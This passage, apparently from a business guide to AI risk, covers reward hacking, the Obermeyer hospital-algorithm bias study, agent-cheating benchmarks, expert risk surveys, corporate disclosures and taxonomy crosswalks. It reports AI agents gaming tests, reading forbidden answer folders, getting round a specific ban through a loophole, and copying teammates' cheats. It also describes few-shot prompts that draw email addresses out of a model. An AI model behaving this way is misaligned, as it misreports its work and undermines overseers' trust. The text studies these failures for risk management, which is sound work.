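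*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style guide to training systems by reward, gives a formal definition from Skalse and colleagues. A reward is "hackable" if a system can increase it while decreasing the true reward. In other words, there are two ways of behaving, A and B, for which:

proxy(B) > proxy(A), but true value(B) < true value(A)

Checking the order scores higher than asking for documents on one measure (96 against 88) but lower on the other (40 against 85). *SpecBench* (2026), a study of coding agents, notes that Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every proxy can be hacked, so the retailer shouldn't expect to find a perfect measure. But the proof shows only that a harmful way to raise the score exists, and a system may never find it. Better systems search more effectively, which is one reason a measure that worked for years can fail after an upgrade.

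The right fix depends on where the loophole is. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed scores from environments that let a system bypass the task. The closure rate is a flawed score, so the retailer has to change it. If the chatbot could mark the complaints it handles as closed, a better score would not help, and the retailer would have to remove that permission.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends recording the real results separately from the training reward. The retailer could phone 50 randomly chosen customers with closed complaints each week. About two of the 50 would still have a problem if the chatbot checks orders, compared with about 29 if it keeps asking for documents. The retailer should be careful about also using these calls to score the chatbot, because they would then become another target.

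### A hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

The best-known business case is a commercial algorithm that exploited no loophole. US hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use algorithms to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of these algorithms at a large academic hospital. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply tools of this type to roughly 200 million Americans a year.

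The algorithm used insurance claims to predict how much a patient would cost in the following year, and the hospital treated a high predicted cost as a sign of high need. Sick people usually cost more, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the algorithm gave them lower scores than equally sick White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference in cost, including poverty, discrimination and lower trust in doctors.

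The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, about 26% more than the 3.8 among White patients. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed. This raised the share of Black patients in the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

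To test whether the target was the cause, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. None used race as an input. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
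| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black and identified more of the illness. It was worse at finding expensive patients, so it is less useful to a hospital that mainly wants to save money.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758, without changing the input data or the training method.

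*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the original findings come from one algorithm at one medical centre. The manufacturer's check makes it unlikely that the hospital was a special case, but it doesn't cover other companies' algorithms. The study measured who would get help but didn't measure whether patients became healthier as a result.

Using cost to allocate care could reflect a wrong measure or a wrong objective, depending on what the programme was for. Cost was a bad measure of a good objective if the programme existed to help the sickest patients. If it existed to reduce spending, cost was a fairly good measure, and the dispute is over whether a hospital should allocate care that way. Obermeyer and colleagues say that reducing costs was at least part of the goal. The hospital would have to decide the programme's purpose before anyone could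 choose the right target.

Human oversight corrected little of the problem. Doctors could consider patients with lower scores, but 19.2% of enrolled patients were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked randomly among patients with similar scores. Choosing the sickest patients at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

### Systems that exploit the gap

The hospital algorithm only calculated a score. An AI agent can also change files, choose which customers to ask for feedback, or look for the answers to a test, so it has more ways to improve its results without doing the work.

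Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested this partly with ordinary office tasks. In one, a customer-service model had to send each customer a link for rating the conversation, and the researchers checked whether it left out the link more often for angry customers than for friendly ones. In another, a sales model could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. Every frontier model they tested exploited its instructions at least sometimes in most of the eight settings. The researchers also compared four pairs of open models before and after reasoning training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. This training increased the rate of exploitation by 32% to 170%. However, most of the models dated from 2025.

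Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, tested nine newer agents in September. Each task set up an expectation of honest work and planted a chance to cheat. In the "knowledge work" tasks, for example, the agent had to prepare documents for a client, and a log file revealed where to find a competitor's finished version. Merely noticing the log didn't count as cheating, but reading or copying the competitor's work did. The overall score averages ten categories, including mathematics, writing, software and agreeing with a user's opinions. These are five of the nine agents:

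| Agent | Overall cheating score | Knowledge work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 40% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 55% |

The overall score can mislead a company that wants a model for one kind of work. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated less overall than Grok 4.7, but it cheated in every knowledge-work task.

These figures don't show how often agents cheat in normal use, because every task contained a temptation. They also depend heavily on the test. Cheating fell sharply when Phan and colleagues changed one sentence in a chess task so that the agent had to show its own chess ability, not simply beat the best chess programs. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) reports that four models cheated at rates of 78% to 100% on one older test and at most 2% on another. A supplier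 that advertises a low rate should therefore say which test it used.

Cheating also makes it harder to know what a system can do. METR (2026) estimated the length of software tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considers neither figure a robust measurement. An agent the retailer is considering may likewise have earned a high benchmark score by cheating rather than by being good at the work.

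### How cheating spreads between agents

Companies increasingly have agents work in teams and share records of what they have done. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied whether one agent's cheating affects the others. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, and Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem and could run tests on its code. One test had the wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. An honest agent could report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed. Vaid counted it as cheating when an agent made the faulty test pass anyway. The main results come from different experiments, so small differences between the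 rows mean little:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team with an empty record, after reading that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| Seeing only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| Seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" | 94% |
| Seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Vaid traced the 33% to the sentence about acceptance. Of the 68 agents that worked alone and were given this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not given it. Deployers write many such sentences themselves. A retailer that tells its agents "a complaint counts as resolved when the customer stops replying" may be encouraging them to cheat.

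Agents may have copied the cheats because they took the "accepted" label as permission. They copied the same cheat less often when the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance (68% instead of 96%). They may also have copied because the record gave them a method that works, which would explain why many copied even rejected cheats. If both explanations are true, the retailer should keep bad solutions out of shared records as well as marking them as bad, though Vaid did not test whether removing them stops the spread.

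In a larger experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the overall cheating rate rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test. Warnings were much less effective after a cheat had been accepted. In a separate experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after seeing both an accepted cheat and a warning.

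The evidence that cheating becomes a lasting habit is weaker. When agents moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. But when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

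Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, accounted for about 80% of the agents. Every task was also a programming problem with a test that no honest solution could pass, and most customer complaints are not like that. The effect is not universal either. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Still, a company that tests one agent at a time could badly underestimate how likely the same agent is to cheat in a team.

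### Do ethics principles and fairness reviews already cover this?

A company with an ethics programme could reasonably think it has dealt with these failures. PwC, for example, offers to identify the ethical risks of each client's system and check it for bias. A competent ethics review should notice that a chatbot has instructions to refuse refunds the company owes. Fairness reviews compare results between groups, which is also how Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem at the hospital.

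The usual reply is that these reviews examine what a system is for and what results it produces, but not the objective it was trained on. The hospital case supports this. Stoyanovich and Wood, in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a university course reader, reprint the study beside an article by Kusner and Loftus on common fairness tests. Applying several such tests to the hospital's figures gives these results:

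| Question | Answer | Looks fair? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the algorithm use race as an input? | No | Yes |
| Does the hospital select Black patients less often? | No; they are 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those automatically selected | Yes |
| Do patients with the same score have similar costs? | Roughly; $5,147 for Black and $4,995 for White patients at the median score | Yes |
| Do patients with the same score have similar health? | No; 4.8 and 3.8 chronic conditions at the selection line | No |

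The first three checks would have reassured the hospital. The second even makes the algorithm seem to favour Black patients, because it does not adjust for the fact that they were sicker. Only the last check compares the score with what the programme was meant to do. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that ethics and compliance teams may have lacked the knowledge of fairness metrics needed for an audit. But knowing these metrics might not have been enough if the teams had still accepted cost as the right outcome to measure.

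*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) recommends writing down both an algorithm's "ideal target", which is what it should predict, and its "actual target", which is what it does predict. The playbook warns that no automated check can reveal a mismatch, because software can't determine what the company wanted. In its example, the head of the team that uses the algorithm says only that it predicts "risk", and the reviewer has to look in the developer's promotional materials to learn that it predicts cost.

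An ethics review that included this comparison would catch many wrong measures. So the reply is right about common practice but doesn't show that ethics reviews are the wrong place for the work. A deployer can ask the supplier of a predictive model which variable it predicts. Getting the equivalent information about a large language model is harder because its developer may have used many rewards and kept the details private. The retailer can still review the part of the objective that it writes itself, including its instructions and targets.

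Adding an ethical principle to those instructions helps, but not reliably. Roth and colleagues gave five models 89 computer tasks and left the solutions and tests in a folder named "admin". They compared the models' behaviour with no warning, with a general warning to avoid unintended solutions, and with an instruction not to read the folder.

| Model | No warning | General warning | Told not to read the folder |
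|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The general warning is the closest to an ethics principle. It roughly halved cheating in four models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated more. The specific instruction worked much better, but the retailer can give one only for a loophole it already knows about. GLM-5.2 got around even the specific instruction, in one case by reasoning that it banned reading the files but not running them. If the retailer knows about such a folder, it should remove the agent's access to it.

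Ethics reviews and instructions do little to prevent goal misgeneralisation. A reviewer who examined the purchasing agent would find a sensible objective, an accurate measure and good results in every ordinary case. It would be more useful for the retailer to test cases where the intended aim and a likely substitute lead to different choices, such as a cheap offer from a supplier that often delivers broken goods. If the agent keeps choosing the cheap offer, it has probably learned to look for low prices. But these tests cover only the substitutes someone has thought of, so the retailer also needs to limit the agent's spending.

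## Economic and societal risks: who is harmed and who is responsible

The economic and societal headings in business taxonomies cover harms such as job losses, concentration of power, misinformation and unequal access to AI. PwC adds that automation may shift demand to different skills and that "echo-chambers" could develop between machines. These headings are hard to use in a company's risk register because most of the harm falls on people outside the company, and no company can prevent it alone.

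### Why the register leaves these harms out

Suppose the retailer replaces 50 call-centre workers, who each earn $40,000 a year, with an AI agent that costs $500,000 a year. The retailer saves $1.5 million a year. If the workers need six months on average to find similar jobs, they lose $1 million in wages between them. A month's severance pay covers about $170,000 of this, and the workers bear the rest, about $830,000. At most, the register would list the severance pay and perhaps some bad publicity.

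Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. The retailer may still be right to close its call centre, because the savings are larger than the loss and customers may get lower prices. But its managers are unlikely to consider the loss to outsiders, because they never see it.

The retailer also couldn't protect these jobs for long by itself. If its competitors automate and cut their prices, it may lose customers and have to dismiss the same workers a year later. It contributes even less to the concentration of power. Buying one chatbot from a large developer makes almost no difference, but thousands of companies may make the same choice. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) looked for AI suppliers in the annual reports that UK listed companies published in 2025. Microsoft appeared in 98 reports, Google in 47, Amazon in 42 and OpenAI in 38. Most reports named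 no supplier, so the real pattern could be different.

Liability differs from the other items on PwC's economic list because it is by definition a cost to the company. If a law made the retailer pay six months' wages to everyone it replaced with AI, the whole $1 million would appear in the register.

### Structural risk and the pressure to launch early

Most of PwC's economic items are what Google DeepMind's researchers call structural risks, which no single actor could have prevented, but its societal items are more mixed. The table matches PwC's items to the MIT repository's subdomains and DeepMind's groups.

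| PwC's item | Closest research category | Kind of threat |
|---|---|---|
| Job displacement; inequality | Inequality and worse jobs | Structural |
| Concentration of power; intelligence divide | Concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits | Mostly structural |
| Misinformation and manipulation | Disinformation at scale; false information | Misuse if deliberate, a mistake if not |
| Autonomous weapons; surveillance and warfare | Weapons and mass harm; surveillance at scale | Misuse |
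| Liability | None | A consequence of other harms |
| None | Competitive races; governance failure; environmental harm | Structural |

A company that treats "societal risk" as a single category could choose the wrong response. Checking customers' identities may stop someone from using its service for propaganda, but it does not reduce inequality.

The most important risk missing from PwC's list is probably the competitive race, in which companies or countries release AI before it is safe because they fear falling behind. Peter Slattery, who helped build the MIT repository, calls it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*.

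An invented example shows how this pressure works. The retailer and one rival each have a new refund agent that needs three more months of testing. Launching early saves a company $500,000. If only one of them launches early, it also takes $1.5 million in profit from the other. But each untested agent does $5 million of harm to customers, of which its owner has to pay back only $1 million. Compared with a world in which both wait, the retailer's results are:

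| | Rival waits | Rival launches early |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer waits | $0 | −$1.5 million |
| Retailer launches early | +$1 million | −$0.5 million |

The retailer is $1 million better off launching early, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same figures, so both launch early and each ends up $500,000 worse off than if both had waited. Their customers bear $8 million in uncompensated harm. A promise to wait would be fragile, because each company would gain by breaking it. A testing rule that binds both companies would prevent this outcome. So would making each company pay for all the harm it causes, because launching early would then always lose money.

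Real companies do give in to this kind of pressure, like those that told EY they had bypassed governance to meet a deadline.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to developers. A developer that restricts a dangerous capability, or spends more on protecting its model from theft, puts itself at a competitive disadvantage, while most of the benefit goes to society. One surveyed expert was more hopeful and thought a little coordination could help a lot. For example, developers could set up a jointly owned insurance company and use it to police one another. This expert was less sure that anything similar would work between countries.

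### What 272 experts expect

The survey behind that paper is the fullest attempt so far to compare AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and can then revise their answers. The survey ran for three rounds, from September to November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round. To qualify, they needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance.

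The experts considered the 24 subdomains of the MIT repository, but for most questions each person rated only the risks they knew about. The number of experts per risk therefore ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The scale covered ten areas of harm, including these two:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
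|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

A risk could also reach the top level through other kinds of damage, such as a global collapse of democracy. An expert who gave the five levels 10, 20, 30, 25 and 15 points would put the chance of catastrophe at 15%. The expert's average severity, with each level's number weighted by its share of the points, would be 3.15.

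The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue what they already do but add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | With mitigations |
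|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive races | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers skills such as deception or weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. It overlaps with the weapons category, which covers only deliberate use of AI by a person.

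Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With mitigations, five were still above 10%: the three shown in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). No risk fell below 5%.

The chance of a catastrophe from misalignment, which the study calls AI pursuing its own goals, fell by eight points, from about 17% under business as usual to 9%. The business-as-usual figure is higher than the one for false information. False information is in the top five and misalignment isn't because the ranking uses average severity, and the experts thought false information was more likely to do moderate damage. A company that copies only the top five into its risk register would miss a risk that the experts considered more likely to end in catastrophe than false information.

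The grid in the retailer's risk register would do even worse. A 21.5% chance over five years is about 4.7% a year if the chance is the same every year. That falls in the lowest likelihood band, so all five risks in the table would score lower than a chatbot that misquotes delivery dates.

### How far to trust the percentages

The figures are averages of what experts believe, and nobody can yet check them against events. The intervals show how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts, but don't allow for the possibility that experts in general are wrong. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried about AI, and that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. Most of the experts came from Europe or North America.

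The broad definition of catastrophe matters at least as much. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would be $100 billion, which counts as catastrophic even if society is flourishing. That loss is in the same severity level as human extinction, so a reader who sees "12% chance of catastrophe" and thinks only of mass death will misread the result. Forecasting tournaments that used a much higher threshold, around 800 million deaths, gave probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The two sets of figures are probabilities of different events, so the gap between them doesn't show that either is wrong.

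The experts' percentages can't be combined into an overall chance of catastrophe, because the risks aren't independent. A race between developers, for example, could make several of them worse at once. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 85%. The experts didn't estimate the combined chance.

The comparison between the scenarios is also rough. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" short, so one expert may have imagined a few company policies and another a new law. The largest reductions were for risks that started high, perhaps because these are easier to reduce or only because they had further to fall. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask the experts which safeguards would work.

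The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design but, according to Saeri and colleagues, did not influence how they collected, analysed or reported the data. Two of the many experts listed as co-authors work at the bank. It is hard to see how a bank would gain from these particular results.

The study is reasonable evidence that people who work on AI risk take a wide range of severe harms seriously, but much weaker evidence about whether a particular risk is at 12% or 5%.

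### Those most exposed and those most responsible

The experts also used five-point scales to rate how vulnerable different groups are to each risk and how responsible they are for addressing it. They gave AI users and "affected stakeholders", such as consumers and employees, a median vulnerability of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, but rated the responsibility of affected stakeholders at only 2 or 3 for most risks. Developers of general-purpose models got 3 or 4 for vulnerability and 4 or 5 for responsibility. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also got 4 or 5 for responsibility. The experts rated companies that supply computing power and data among the least vulnerable, usually at 2, and gave them comparatively little responsibility.

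In dangerous industries, the people at risk are normally not the people responsible for safety. Airline passengers could die in a crash, for example, but they aren't expected to inspect the engines. Aviation has mandatory standards, enforcement and liability, which give manufacturers and airlines strong reasons to protect passengers. Saeri and colleagues argue that such mechanisms are new or missing for AI, so the people at risk have little recourse and those responsible are under little pressure to protect them. Competition could weaken safety efforts by both developers and governments, the two groups the experts hold most responsible, because developers under pressure to move fast may also press governments for weaker rules.

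The retailer is a deployer, and the experts gave deployers moderate to high responsibility for many risks. How responsible it is for the call-centre workers it dismissed is disputed. One expert argued that chatbot makers are no more responsible for those workers than solar-panel makers are for coal miners, and that the duty falls on the call-centre operators who adopt the technology. Others placed most of the responsibility for AI's harms with the companies "upstream" that build the models. The disagreement is largely about what each party owes to others, so more data wouldn't settle it.

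It is also partly a result of how the survey defined responsibility. A single rating combined an actor's obligation to act, its ability to act and its part in causing the harm. In the call centre example, these apply to different parties. The developer made the automation possible, the retailer decided to dismiss people, and the government can support the incomes of those who lose their jobs. The retailer can at least address its own part by giving long notice, retraining some staff and moving others to the complaints its agent handles badly. A "who bears the loss" field in the register would also help managers see when most of the loss falls on someone else.

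### What companies tell investors

Company filings show which AI risks companies consider important enough to publish. Public companies in the United States must describe the most significant risks to the company or its securities in the "Risk Factors" section of the 10-K, their yearly report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 of these filings from over 7,000 companies for words such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". The share of companies that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. In the latest filings, 26% of companies mentioned AI as a risk but did not mention it in the description of their business.

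To identify these risks, the researchers read the 2024 filings of 50 companies. They chose 20 at random and added the ten largest US technology companies and another 20 that had just begun to mention AI and did so only as a risk. Two researchers independently labelled 444 sentences as legal, competitive, reputational or societal, using more than one label where needed, then settled their disagreements. They sorted the societal risks further using the MIT repository's categories. The table gives the average number of sentences per filing.

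| Group | Legal | Competitive | Reputational | Societal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random companies | 8 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Largest technology companies | 17 | 11 | 2 | 8 |
| Companies new to AI risk | 9 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| All 50 | 11 | 8 | 2 | 5 |

Legal, competitive and reputational risks together get about four times as many sentences as societal risks. Even the societal sentences probably overstate the attention to harm outside the company, because their most common topic was cyberattacks, which 27 of the 50 companies mentioned. A company that expects criminals to use AI against it is mainly describing a danger to itself.

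Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no mention of job losses caused by AI, its environmental harm or dangerous capabilities. Their breakdown also has no entries for concentration of power or for AI pursuing its own goals. "Competitive risk" does appear often, but it means nearly the opposite of what it means in the Delphi study. Companies warn investors that they may adopt AI too slowly, while the experts worry that competition will make companies release it too fast.

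More recent counts show that mentions are still increasing. The Conference Board's *AI risks disclosure 2025* (2025) found that 72% of S&P 500 companies reported AI risks, up from 12% in 2023, based on filings available by mid-August 2025. By April 2026, the 2025 figure had reached 83%, according to PR Newswire's *Disclosure of AI Risks Surges from 12% to 83%* (2026). The same announcement reports that only 2.7% of these companies' directors had disclosed expertise in AI.

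Jaworski and Sutton's UK study, published in October 2026, examines how informative AI risk disclosures are. They used a language model to classify passages from 9,821 annual reports and checked it against 474 passages labelled by a person. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of reports that mention AI as a risk rose from 2.8% to 41.2%. But only 4.3% of the 2025 reports were mainly "substantive" about it, meaning that they described how the harm could happen and gave concrete details such as a safeguard or a measurable target. Most of the others only named an area of risk.

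Harm to other people also got little attention in these reports. In 2025, 27.4% mentioned strategic or competitive risks from AI, compared with 8.5% for effects on the workforce and 2.9% for environmental effects. These shares are approximate because the model was less reliable at sorting risks into types than at finding them. A manual check found that only four reports from the whole period described harm that had already happened, though this count is better evidence of what companies publish than of how often AI causes harm.

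### Why disclosure law favours risks to investors

Securities law explains much of this pattern. Companies must disclose "material" risks, which Bloomberg Government's *SEC's 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026) describes as key uncertainties affecting the organisation's performance, operations, reputation or interests. The retailer's $830,000 of uncompensated job losses would not qualify unless they led to something like a strike or a boycott. The Pomerantz Monitor's *The Impact of AI on Corporate Risk Reporting* (2026) notes that the SEC has no specific rules on AI disclosure that would change this.

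The threat of lawsuits has the same effect. Investors can sue a company that hid a risk to their money, so company lawyers have a reason to list every such risk. National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) calls the drafting "inherently defensive". Lawyers also have a reason to stay vague, because a detailed account of a system's faults could help someone else sue. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that the largest technology companies often attributed societal risks to misuse by third parties and rarely acknowledged their own role.

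Business risk taxonomies do include harms to outsiders once those harms become expensive for the company. Stanford Law School's *Material by Design* reports that the number of S&P 500 companies mentioning AI bias rose from 70 to 146 in a year, and links the increase to the risk of litigation. An automated system can treat thousands of people unfairly in the same way before anyone notices, and each case may lead to a claim.

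Even the most extreme risks have to fit this form. When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, it devoted 93 of the filing's 335 pages to risk factors, including AI-assisted weapons and AI that acts without human intervention. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a passage on models that develop too quickly for adequate safety measures. The passage lists safety incidents, regulatory intervention and reputational harm as consequences that "could adversely affect our business".

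Better disclosure rules could make such statements more specific without widening what they cover. Under the UK's corporate governance code, boards should declare whether their material safeguards worked, starting with financial years from January 2026. Jaworski and Sutton think this may lead to more concrete statements about AI. But the code doesn't apply to companies on AIM, London's market for smaller companies, where only 6.4% of reports in 2025 mentioned AI as a risk.

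## Do the categories cover what goes wrong? Comparisons and a worked case

Researchers and auditors have compared risk taxonomies with one another and applied them to records of real incidents to see whether the taxonomies cover what goes wrong.

### How a crosswalk is made

To match two frameworks in a crosswalk, someone reads the definition of each category in one, looks for overlapping definitions in the other, and records how well they fit. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, matched the categories of Eticas, an AI audit firm, to 18 outside frameworks. They used five standard labels:

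| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Both categories mean the same thing | Leaks of personal data, and IBM's "revealing personal information in output" |
| Close | They mean nearly the same thing | Leaks of personal data, and NIST's "data privacy" |
| Broad | The other category is wider | Worse outcomes for protected groups, and NIST's "harmful bias or homogenisation" |
| Narrow | The other category is narrower | Leaks of personal data, and the AI Act's rule on confidentiality attacks |
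| Related | They are connected but different in kind | Unfair outcomes, and the unrepresentative data that cause them |

The last example is invented, and the others come from the Eticas crosswalk.

Exact matches are often hard to find. For "worse outcomes for protected groups", Galdon Clavell and colleagues record ten matches across eight frameworks. Nine are close, one is broad and none is exact. The MIT repository and the AI Act each have two matching categories, so a company that wants a single counterpart in either framework has to drop one of the two categories.

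One of the close matches pairs a harm, the Eticas category of discrimination, with an activity, the ISO/IEC 42001 requirement to assess a system's impact. If a consultant reduces the crosswalk to a table of ticks, the reader sees only that the ISO standard "covers" discrimination.

Close matches also can't be chained. The same Eticas category is close to IBM's "output fairness", but ISO's requirement to carry out an assessment is not close to a measure of fair outputs, so a company that links ISO to IBM through Eticas would create a false match.

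Other matches are in name only. PwC's "control" heading is about AI that people can't stop, while the "controls" in ISO/IEC 42001 are safeguards of every kind. Software that compares headings would probably link the two.

Some categories have no single counterpart because the frameworks sort risks by different criteria. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sorting by subject, by cause and by consequence. For example, "attack by a criminal" is a cause that could match a data leak, a wrong payment or a system failure in a list of consequences.

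### What 18 frameworks cover

The table counts how many of the 18 frameworks have a match for at least one risk in each of Eticas's eight public categories.

| Eticas category | Close or exact match | Weaker match only | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and fairness | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Transparency and explainability | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Security and misuse | 11 | 2 | 5 |
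| Reliability | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Governance | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| AI agents | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Environmental impact | 4 | 0 | 14 |

Almost all general frameworks cover bias, privacy and security, but fewer cover agents. The AI Act and NIST's main framework have only weak matches for agent risks, and ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's generative AI profile have none. Galdon Clavell and colleagues say this is because agents became common after most of these documents were finished or nearly finished. They advise companies to add a framework written for agents, such as OWASP's list, the Cloud Security Alliance's agent profile or AIUC-1, a certification standard from 2025.

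They also say that only such purpose-built frameworks cover agents. Their own table doesn't quite support this, because it also lists close matches with two general taxonomies, IBM's AI Risk Atlas and AIR 2024. It shows no match with the MIT repository, although the repository has a subdomain for multi-agent risks and Eticas has a group of risks called "multi-agent integrity". A blank cell may mean only that nobody recorded a match. A low count may also reflect a framework's narrow scope rather than a gap, since some of the 18 frameworks cover a single subject, such as privacy.

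A coverage table can't reveal a category that Eticas itself left out, so Galdon Clavell and colleagues also looked for each of NIST's twelve generative AI risks in their own taxonomy. They found seven directly and four in part. The twelfth, intellectual property, was missing except for leaks of confidential information, and they reported the gap. This is a better test, but it can find gaps only in subjects that NIST lists. NIST's list omits loss of control, so the test would not detect that a taxonomy omitted it too.

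Eticas does name "loss of meaningful human control", but in a category it considers unfinished and has not yet published.

A match also doesn't show that anyone can test for the risk. Galdon Clavell and colleagues show how to test for leaks of personal data, using published results for a 2023 version of GPT-4. When a user asked for email addresses from earlier in the model's input without giving examples, the model never revealed them. Given one example of such a disclosure, it revealed addresses in 51% of trials, and given three, in 84%. The average is 45%, but Eticas grades the model on the worst result because an average would hide how easily the protection fails. Evidence from this one test is relevant to seven of the frameworks, and this kind of reuse is the main practical benefit of a good crosswalk. The example supports the point that lists alone are not enough, though Eticas sells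 audits and so has an interest in showing this.

AIR 2024 is now mainly useful as a record of the risks that governments and companies had put in writing by 2024. Zeng and colleagues built it by extracting 314 types of risk from eight government regulations and 16 company policies and arranging them in four tiers. The broadest tier has four groups: system and operational risks, content safety, societal risks, and legal and rights risks. A related benchmark tests models against the taxonomy. Galdon Clavell and colleagues find 314 types too many for planning an audit. Most would be irrelevant to a retailer with one chatbot.

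### Software that suggests the risks

A company can also use software to do the matching. *Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a free IBM tool that links nine taxonomies, including NIST's framework and the MIT repository. The user describes a planned system and chooses a taxonomy. A language model then proposes risks from that taxonomy, and the user reviews them. For each risk, the tool shows the definition, related risks in other taxonomies, possible safeguards and available tests. For example, it proposes risks such as data privacy and confabulation for a chatbot that assesses patients' symptoms.

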